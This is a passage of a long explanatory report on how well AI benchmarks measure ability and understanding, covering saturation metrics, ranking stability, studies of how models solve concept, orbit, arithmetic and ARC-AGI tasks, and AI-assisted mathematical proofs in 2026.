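| Only complete real-world tasks, or some of them | Under 10% |

Of the definitions that articles did give, 47.8% were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. At least some of the questions in 27% of the benchmarks came from whatever source was convenient. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that people sit without calculators. The numbers in its problems are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on AIME would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

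The review shows that many benchmark makers do little to justify their claims. The reviewers read the articles but did not retest the models, so the review does not establish how many of the claims are false. A benchmark with no written justification may still be a good test. The reviewers' judgments were also somewhat subjective. When two people separately reviewed 46 articles, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

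Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to test statistically whether benchmark scores measure ability. Psychologists estimate a trait they cannot see, such as extraversion, from patterns in the answers to many questions. Applied to language models, the same method finds one dominant factor, but Kearns argues that this factor mostly reflects model size. Methods based on scaling laws account for size but ignore measurement error. Kearns combines the two approaches in a statistical model where a language model's size influences its abilities, and its abilities produce its scores, with some error. When he fitted this combined model to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the dominant factor disappeared, and the model predicted scores on held-out tests better than the method based on scaling laws.

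Kearns reasons that even if every mathematics benchmark has flaws, many of them together should give a better estimate of ability. This is better than treating each score as the ability itself, and it works if the flaws are independent. But if a company trains its models on material resembling all the popular mathematics benchmarks, the scores will rise together, and the combined estimate will overstate the models' ability.

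Epoch AI leaves open a similar question about why models' scores in very different subjects are strongly correlated. Models may have some general capability, a little like IQ in people, or companies may buy training data for every subject before each release. These explanations have different implications for the models' understanding, and researchers can't distinguish them from the correlation alone. They would need tests that examine how models reach correct answers.

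### When a test can no longer register progress

A saturated benchmark is one on which the best models can no longer be told apart. Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks by comparing the scores of the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅:

S = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

SE² = (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n

SE is the expected random error in the gap, and n is the number of questions. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. Twenty-nine of the benchmarks had an S of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation.

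The square root of n is an unusual choice, since the ordinary formula for random error uses n. With 10,000 questions and scores of 95% and 93%, S is 0.70, just enough to count as high. With n in place of √n, it would be practically zero. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root so that a few very large benchmarks would not distort the results. When they tried n, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% remained in the same category. Their comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than their finding that nearly half are saturated, which depends partly on how they defined saturation.

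The researchers expected private test questions to slow saturation but found no difference between private and public benchmarks. Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so they could have missed quite a large effect. The finding is still plausible, because private questions prevent models from memorising answers but not from improving. Of the benchmarks over five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those under two, but this difference could be chance. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age.

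A benchmark can saturate because models have the ability it tests. By June 2024 the top models had similar reported scores of over 95% on GSM8K, largely because they could do school arithmetic. The best models in the GSM1k study did about as well on new problems as on old ones.

On other tests the models tie because the scoring throws information away. Dong and colleagues rescored published results from several agent benchmarks, including ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which better solutions earn more points. They split the models into 46 older and 95 newer ones, and counted how many groups each scoring rule could reliably tell apart among the ten best newer models:

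| Rule for scoring the same attempts | Groups among the newer top ten | Older models that score zero on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Pass by matching the median human | 1 | 9% |
| Pass by matching the contest winner | 2 | 89% |
| Graded score with credit above the median human | 3 | 0% |

Nearly half of all attempts beat the median human, but pass/fail scoring doesn't record by how much. A higher pass mark separates the newest models but makes nearly all the older ones look equally useless, which hides how much models have improved.

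The graded score is

log(J/J_base)/log(J_ref/J_base)

where J is the quantity that matters, such as a program's speed, J_base is a baseline, and J_ref is the human or expert result. Scores below 0 count as 0 and scores above 3 count as 3. If the expert doubled the program's speed, an agent that also doubles it scores 1, one that makes it four times as fast scores 2, and one that makes it eight times as fast scores 3. Pass/fail scoring would treat all three agents as equal.

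Dong and colleagues reran four models on 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench, in which agents work through a computer's command line. Three of the models had the same number of passes. On one task, speeding up an investment calculation, these three passed every run, but Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times as fast, while the other two made it 1.3 times as fast. Each model had only three tries per task, so this is good evidence about that task but weak evidence about which model is best overall.

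Graded scoring has limited use because many tasks have no quantity to grade. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks compare a number with a threshold. Samples from three other benchmarks contained no such tasks, including SWE-bench Verified, where a repair to a program either works or does not. On two other benchmarks, giving credit for performance above the human standard did not make the ranking clearer.

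SWE-bench Verified overstates agents' ability because its weak tests accept some incorrect repairs. It also can't rank the best agents, since the top ten are all within 3.6 points of one another. Together, those ten solve only 91% of the tasks, so there are still tasks that none of them has solved.

Inflated scores and saturated benchmarks have opposite implications for the claim that capability is outrunning understanding. If scores overstate ability, capability is less far ahead than it looks. If a benchmark is saturated, capability may be further ahead than it looks, because models may have improved a great deal since their scores stopped rising. Saturation is therefore not evidence that progress has stopped, and it doesn't show that models are worse than their scores suggest.

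### Rankings that survive bad scores

Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, accepts nearly all the criticisms of them but still defends their use. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he writes that statisticians would have locked the test questions in a vault, while machine learning researchers put them on the internet and competed over them for years. The field made enormous progress by chasing the scores, even though this practice should have made them meaningless.

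His explanation is that models can keep the same ranking even when their scores change. The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. In 2019, Benjamin Recht, who had shared the 2017 award with Rahimi, built a new test set for it with colleagues. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate*, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. Hardt adds that researchers also trained the main ImageNet designs from scratch on ImageNot, a collection of messy web images designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, and got the same ranking. A developer who picked the design with the higher ImageNet score was therefore usually picking the better design, even though the score was wrong.

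The defence is weaker for language models, as Hardt himself says. The ImageNet designs all trained on the same images, whereas each language model has had its own training data, and some have had more practice for a given test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) addresses this by giving every model the same practice first. The study tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, once as released and once after further training on each benchmark's own practice questions. Two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time when the models were tested as released, and about 88% of the time after equal practice.

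This is good evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement. It also fits the finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities. But the models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, and outsiders often cannot retrain leading models. The method also measures how good a model could become with further training, so someone who wants to use a model as it is would still need the ordinary score.

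Rankings also hold only if an error affects all the models in roughly the same way. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) reports that switching the grader to another company's AI model raised scores by about 11.5 points but left the order of the agents unchanged. The HAL grader, by contrast, mostly penalised one scaffold, and correcting it reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise comparisons between runs. In the GSM1k study, contamination helped some model families and not others. When models score very close together, even random changes can reverse their order. Stricter tests on SWE-bench Verified reversed 8 of 18 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, but so did deleting the same share of passes at random.

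Hardt sees two further problems. First, language models do many things, so leaderboards combine many tests into one ranking. Adding a few weak models to such a ranking can change the order of the strongest. Second, models are becoming better than the people who grade them. AI graders favour their own answers, and when the model under test is at least as good as the grader, the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgments would.

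Hardt's history supports the claim that capability can outrun researchers' understanding. Developers improved their models for decades by following rankings, though nobody had worked out why the rankings were reliable. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) thinks the imbalance continues, because companies have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for making meaningful tests at the frontier.

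The defence is much weaker as evidence that a model understands, because a stable ranking shows which model does better but not how. Two image classifiers might both recognise cows by the grass around them. Tests on new photographs of cows in fields would then rank the two in the same order every time, with the one better at spotting grass ahead.

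## Tests that look behind correct answers

Tests of how models reach their answers have shown that some language models define a concept correctly and then misapply it, and that one network predicts orbits almost perfectly without using Newton's law of gravity. Many of these failures are harder to interpret than they first seemed, and most come from models that are now outdated. In 2026, models' scores on a benchmark designed to defeat memorisation rose from below 1% to nearly 100%.

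### What machine understanding could mean

The best-known argument that correct answers do not prove understanding comes from the philosopher John Searle, who published it in 1980. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with an English rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the shapes that the rules prescribe, and passes back answers that a Chinese speaker would find sensible, though he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argued that a computer also manipulates symbols by their shape alone, so running a program can never be enough to make it understand.

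Many critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Other critics proposed connecting the room to cameras and robot arms, so that its symbols would relate to the world. Searle thought the cameras would only supply more symbols.

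Neither exchange settled the matter, and the example relies on an intuition about a situation nobody could be in. A model of Chinchilla's size performs about 140 billion operations for each token. A man doing one operation per second would need about 4,400 years to write a single token, and it is hard to be confident about what such a system would understand.

Ned Block made a different argument in 1981, when he imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a huge table of sensible conversations. It would behave intelligently, but the intelligence would belong to the people who wrote the table. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that people who think language models only match word patterns are treating them as real-world approximations of this machine.

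The usual reply is that nobody could build a table that stores a response for every possible conversation. If ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10^80 conversations of 80 words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. A real model must therefore compute most of its replies. But it could compute them with many shortcuts, so the fact that nobody could build the table does not prove that a model has learned any rules.

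Searle's conclusion covers every program, so no experiment on a language model could count against it. Block's argument is more useful to experimenters because it makes understanding depend on how a system produces its answers, which they can investigate.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills. Developers can buy skill at any one task with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. Leaving out some weights, his measure averages this ratio over many tasks:

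difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

If two systems start with the same knowledge and learn to play a new game equally well, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, draw a similar line between capability and intelligence. Calculators are better than people at arithmetic, but nobody calls them intelligent, because they cannot adapt their methods to new kinds of problems. Physicists, by contrast, extended the inverse square law by analogy from gravity to electrical forces and sound. Krakauer and colleagues call this doing "more with less". They thought language models had at best shown capability, and that the models' intelligence was unproven.

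They also count speed and low energy use as part of intelligence, but these are less convincing tests of understanding. A slow student who finally grasps a proof understands it as well as a quick one does. They also require ideas to carry over to new problems, which is a better test and resembles the modest standard of a correct rule that works in new cases.

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding, and think it is wrong to ask whether language models as a class understand. At the lowest level, a model has a single internal representation, called a feature, for the many ways of describing the same thing. At the next, it connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. At the highest, it replaces many memorised facts with a compact rule, as the network trained on modular addition did.

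Their best example of the lowest level is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This intervention is the most important evidence because it shows that the feature affects the model's answers rather than merely accompanying them.

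On this account, a model can use a rule for one task and a memorised phrase for another, or use both at once, so researchers have to find out which mechanism produces a particular answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) also rejects the argument that a model trained only to predict text can do nothing more sophisticated than recall patterns. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) warns against the opposite mistake. A model can be competent at a task without being an agent with beliefs and desires, and fluent writing is not evidence that it has them.

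### Defining a concept and then misusing it

If someone can explain that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, we usually assume they can recognise one. This assumption works because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will make the same mistake when defining haiku and when writing them, so a few questions will expose it.

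In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) call a set of questions a keystone if a person can answer all of them correctly only by understanding the concept. They argue that exams written for people are valid tests of language models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people. When a model answers the keystone correctly but still gets the concept wrong elsewhere, they call this Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up for Catherine the Great. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

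The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but they often failed to use a concept that they had just defined:

| Task | Published failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Write an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
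| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The published rate for the first task is twice the share of wrong answers, so guessing, which gets half the questions wrong, scores 1. The models' rate of 0.55 therefore means that they got almost three quarters of these questions right.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, and then to judge, in a separate conversation, which it had written. On the same doubled scale, GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning it contradicted itself about a third of the time, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03. In another test, models made up questions, answered them (sometimes with a deliberate small mistake) and graded the answers. o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on this test, scoring 0.66 against 0.46. If both tests measured how coherent a model's concepts are, they should not rank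 the models so differently.

The study's weak point is its comparison with people. The researchers support it with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, rather than with people's scores. The rhyme is a convincing example. But students often recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and then fail to find one, so a definition may be a poor keystone for people too. The researchers also tried stricter keystones that required several correct classifications as well as a definition, and the models improved only modestly. However, to count as understanding the concept, a model then had to get ten further questions right, and a model with 95% accuracy on each question would do that only 60% of the time.

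A second behavioural test alters a familiar problem. In a standard test of whether children understand other people's beliefs, a character finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child has to work out that the character expects chocolate. Keller and Eisenmann describe how Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often answered as if the bag were still opaque. Most adults would pass both versions, so GPT-3.5 seems to have been repeating a familiar answer.

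Pi and colleagues (2025) found another explanation for many of these errors. When they stated explicitly what the character could see through a transparent bag, models often answered correctly. The models could infer what the character believed, but had failed to connect transparency with seeing. A wrong answer can therefore show that a model lacks some knowledge without showing which knowledge it lacks.

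GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and the seven models in the Potemkin study date from 2024 and early 2025. Their mistakes are good evidence that a model can define a concept correctly and still misuse it, but they don't show how often the models of late 2026 do so.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also covers falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

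Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, using the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system. A network that had already learned Newton's law should need only a few examples, but this network's predictions for the remaining points were poor.

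In a larger version of this test, the researchers searched for the formula that best described the network's predicted forces. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

Three of the five formulas left out distance. When the researchers gave a simple statistical method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions every time.

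That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the simple method was given the masses. A planet's own mass affects the force on it but has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could not easily infer it from positions. But the lack of masses can't explain the failure on our solar system, because there the researchers rescaled the forces so that the masses no longer mattered. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses can be inferred from the motions, and the formula was still wrong.

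Vafa and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem in networks trained on moves from the board game Othello. The move a network ranked as most likely was legal about 90% of the time or more. When the researchers trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces. Yet the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one, so the network had learned as much about the board as it needed to predict legal moves.

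Even this partial knowledge was useful for new tasks. A transformer trained on Othello moves learned to judge which player had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without that training. The result supports the view that understanding comes in degrees better than the view that the network had none.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit failure partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as an unrelated symbol. The network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so poorly. Without an accurate map of space, it could hardly work out distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

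Liu and colleagues gave new networks the exact coordinates, with a little noise so that they would learn to recover from their own errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. Newton's law needs only two, because over a short time Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

and the acceleration depends on the force. The researchers then checked how well they could read forces, and the dimensions of the ellipse, from the signals inside each network. A score of 1 means perfectly:

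| Past positions available | Forces | Dimensions of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given two positions, the network seemed to apply Newton's law, and given 100, it seemed to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did. A network that fails to learn Newton's law may therefore still have learned another rule.

But the new experiments were easier than the original. Every simulated star had the same mass, so a network could calculate the acceleration from the current position alone. With only two positions to use, it almost had to compute something like a force. The readings also show only that the information was present in the network, not that the network used it. Unlike Anthropic's researchers in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, Liu and colleagues did not alter the signals to see whether the predictions changed.

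The networks given more past positions also made more accurate predictions. A developer choosing the network with the lowest loss would have picked the one that fitted ellipses, even though Newton's law covers far more cases. This shows that a network can predict better without learning a deeper rule.

Most people would fail the original test. Astronomers used Kepler's ellipses for almost 80 years before Newton published his law, and we would still say that they understood something about planets. But someone who had studied Newtonian mechanics would pass, so it is reasonable to give language models the same problem, since their training text includes a lot of physics. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the models'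 predictions for the other 440 moments were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are more than a year old.

### How language models add

Researchers can also look directly for a rule inside a model. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for one in how four open language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters do arithmetic. They found what they call a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each narrow down the answer. For instance, one neuron in Llama 3 8B becomes active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

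Several such rules together can identify an exact answer, so no single neuron has to calculate it. For 226 − 68, the range rule leaves the numbers from 150 to 180. A rule about last digits could narrow these to 158, 168 and 178, and a second range rule, for results from 140 to 165, would leave only 158.

About 1.5% of the neurons in each of the model's later layers, or roughly 200 per layer, were enough for it to do arithmetic. An automated check matched 91% of these neurons to heuristics that the researchers had defined. When they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The model did not fail completely because other heuristics still supported the right answer.

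Nikankin and colleagues also examined copies of Pythia, another of the models, saved at different points in its training. The heuristics accumulated gradually, and the researchers saw no sign that a different method came first or that a general algorithm took over later. Arithmetic in this model therefore did not develop as it does in the small networks that grok.

A few months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied almost the same models and found something much more orderly. The models represented each number from 0 to 99 as a point on a helix, a line that winds around several circles at once:

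helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a table of numbers fitted to the model. The circle for T = 10 represents the last digit, so 3, 13 and 23 fall in the same place. The circle for T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. The first term, a, represents the number's size.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix to add, the researchers gave it a sum such as 20 + 5 and replaced its internal signals for 20 with the helix for 30. If GPT-J adds with the helix, the score for 35 should rise. The score for the new answer rose by an average of 7.21 over many sums, compared with 8.34 when they copied over all the signals for the new number and 3.09 when they used an ordinary polynomial curve instead. The helix therefore accounted for about 86% of the possible effect in addition, and about two thirds when the problem was to multiply by 1.5.

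Near the end of the calculation, the researchers also found a helix for the sum. They concluded that the models use the Clock method that Nanda and colleagues had described in a small network. But this helix shows only that the models computed the sum, not how, and researchers still dispute whether even small networks use the Clock.

The two studies may be describing the same computation at different levels. A neuron that responds to one circle of a helix is active for, say, every even number, which looks like a heuristic on its own. But the small networks trained on modular addition also combine several partial clues to the answer, and researchers usually call the result an algorithm. Whether we call a computation a rule or a bag of heuristics therefore depends partly on the level at which we choose to describe it.

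GPT-J correctly added two numbers below 100 only 80.5% of the time and Pythia 77.2%, while Llama 3.1 8B managed 98.0%. A model that gets about one easy sum in five wrong does not have a reliable rule for addition, even if it represents numbers in an elegant way.

People also combine memorised facts with shortcuts, such as subtracting 70 from 226 and adding 2 back to work out 226 − 68, and we don't take this as proof that they don't understand subtraction. But most adults can also use the written method, which works for numbers of any length. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that this method depends on handling one digit at a time, while their models treated a number such as 226 as a single symbol. They also studied only models that answered immediately. Many models in 2026 reason in writing first or run a program, so they may not do arithmetic with the heuristics that these older models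 used.

### Puzzles designed to resist memorisation

Chollet turned his definition of intelligence into a benchmark, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. Because the rule differs between puzzles, remembering old answers helps little.

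People do well on these puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version scored 97% and 98%, and together solved all of them. For ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, two to ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. An average person would not necessarily score 100%, since on some puzzles, most of those who tried may have failed.

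Larger models and more training text did not help much with the first version of ARC-AGI. Language models that answered straight away still did poorly on it in March 2026. Progress came from models that reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3, and from programs that organise a model's attempts. By the time ARC-AGI-3 came out that March, The Decoder described both earlier versions as effectively saturated.

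A yearly competition for ARC-AGI-2, whose winning systems must run offline, took longer. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the top score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, and that four teams passed 85%.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and even the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the abilities the games test as exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. It also defines artificial general intelligence, in line with Chollet's idea, as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

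At the launch, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* put people at 100% and the leading AI at 0.26%. Later in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported similarly low scores for two newer models. Then scores rose very quickly:

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Leading AI at the launch in March 2026 | 0.26% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
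| GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% |
| Tufa Labs, winner of the December 2026 competition | 72.56% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, provider adapter | 100% |

The competition has its own conditions, so its score is not directly comparable with the others. The two scores that EconoTimes reported for GPT-6 Astra in October 2026 differ by 37 points. The program that connects a model to the games evidently has a large effect on its score.

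OpenAI had made this complaint in July. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but scored badly on these puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official set-up did not keep the model's earlier reasoning. Letting the model keep that reasoning, and compress its history when it grew too long, tripled its score. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official set-up.

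The objection is fair, although OpenAI had an interest in a higher score. A person playing the same games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, and would also do badly if they kept forgetting it. Some of the low scores therefore reflected missing memory more than an inability to work out rules. On the other hand, a set-up that a company designs after seeing how the games work may contain some of the developers' understanding. This is less of a concern for the score under the standard set-up, which still rose from below 1% to 62.7% within the year.

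These results are stronger evidence of a model's understanding than a high score on a familiar exam, because the model has to find new rules while it plays. They also weaken the 2025 claim by Krakauer and colleagues that intelligence in language models was unproven. But a perfect score does not establish intelligence by Chollet's definition. His measure takes into account everything a system learned beforehand, and a developer can train a model on thousands of similar games. To compare a model's efficiency with a person's, researchers would have to know how much such practice it had.

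Some systems also make their rules visible. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho, which solved all the public demonstration games in July 2026 at a cost of $2,986. Tycho can have a language model write a program that models a game, try to prove that program wrong, and use it to plan. Anyone could look at those games beforehand, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than one on private games. But people can read the program, run it, and check whether its rules are right, which they cannot yet do with the language model's billions of parameters.

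## Performance in research and real work

In November 2026, AI systems contributed central ideas to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a faster algorithm for a classic network problem, both of which people had sought for decades. No model could have memorised either answer, because nobody had found it yet. In tests that same month, the best models still did worse on everyday research tasks than the people who normally do them. Much of the difference between the two cases seems to depend on whether a computer can check the answer.

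### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how often prime numbers occur. The function Li(x) is a good estimate of the number of primes up to x. For x = 10^12 it gives 37,607,950,281, which is too high by 38,263. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that this error grows no faster than a constant times √x log x.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He had already combined two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and he steered Claude towards the corresponding case in the full problem. The proof is derived from a method that Sergei Stepanov used to count the solutions of certain equations. Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution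 is a zero M times, there are at most d/M solutions.

Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. A zero of a polynomial is repeated if the derivative is also zero there, but whole numbers have no derivative in the ordinary sense. Ideas from the simplified version led Alpöge and Claude to try to imitate repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, one of dozens of suggestions that astonished Alpöge. By the end Claude was well ahead of him, and he released the proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it.

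Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Volunteers checked the proof within about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the Lean statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

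The only known rival is a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier but had not finished writing it, and that they are still working through it. Claude could not have recalled a new proof from memory, but it could have recalled many published theorems that the proof uses, which any mathematician working on the problem would also know.

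It is less clear how much insight the proof required. The neuroscientist Tony Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search through chess moves. He writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, but adds that he is no mathematician and that software generated his map of the proof automatically. The √X suggestion sounds more like a mathematical idea than like blind search. But a system that can check its steps can make many bad guesses and keep the good ones, and a finished proof doesn't record the bad guesses. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) notes that Alpöge used an internal model, so outsiders can check the proof but cannot rerun the search.

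### A faster way to connect a network

Suppose a company wants to connect several towns by cable as cheaply as possible, and knows the cost of each possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects every town is a minimum spanning tree. One textbook method sorts the links by cost, then accepts each in turn unless its two towns are already connected, directly or through other towns. Sorting a million links takes about 20 million comparisons, and the number of comparisons per link rises as the network grows. A linear-time algorithm would need only a fixed amount of work per link.

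Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, found a linear-time algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem that makes no random choices. A linear-time method that used random choices already existed, and the best method without them was slower than linear only by a factor of the inverse Ackermann function, which stays below 5 for any network that could physically exist. The new algorithm may therefore save no time in practice, but it settles a question that had been open for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on the problem.

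The division of labour also differed from Alpöge's. Khanna, Putterman and Song say that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra produced the main ideas, which were "entirely generated by AI", with very little intellectual help from them. They verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. This is better evidence of what a model can do alone than the Riemann proof, where Alpöge's long preparation is hard to separate from Claude's ideas. People still chose the problem and decided that the result was worth writing up.

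On the same day, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of Valiant's conjecture that a quantity called the permanent is much harder to compute than the similar-looking determinant. Aaronson's first impression is that the two proofs use similar techniques. Because two companies reached the same longstanding target within hours, it is hard to dismiss any one of these results as a lucky run.

### Correct before anyone understands it

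Mathematicians used to learn that a theorem was true by reading a proof, which also showed them why. With Lean, they can learn that a theorem is true without learning why. The checkers would also have accepted Alpöge's proof if a person had written it, and nobody needed to understand the argument, or Claude, to run the checkers.

Tao listed three of the November results in order of how well people had digested them. With the spanning-tree algorithm added, the position at the end of the month was roughly this:

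| Result | What people could read | How far they had understood it |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth flows can break down under the Euler equations for fluids | A paper written for human readers | The best digested of Tao's three |
| The same for the Navier-Stokes equations, which include viscosity | A readable paper that needed a proper rewrite | The general strategy was clear |
| The Riemann hypothesis | Lean code and an unfinished guide | Most of the argument still needed explaining |
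| Linear-time spanning trees | A paper its authors had simplified | Well enough for them to simplify it |

Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, but reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements and proves none of them outright. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, rewrote the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/220 of its original length. The shorter version passed the same kind of checks. So people may well understand this proof before long, partly with AI's help.

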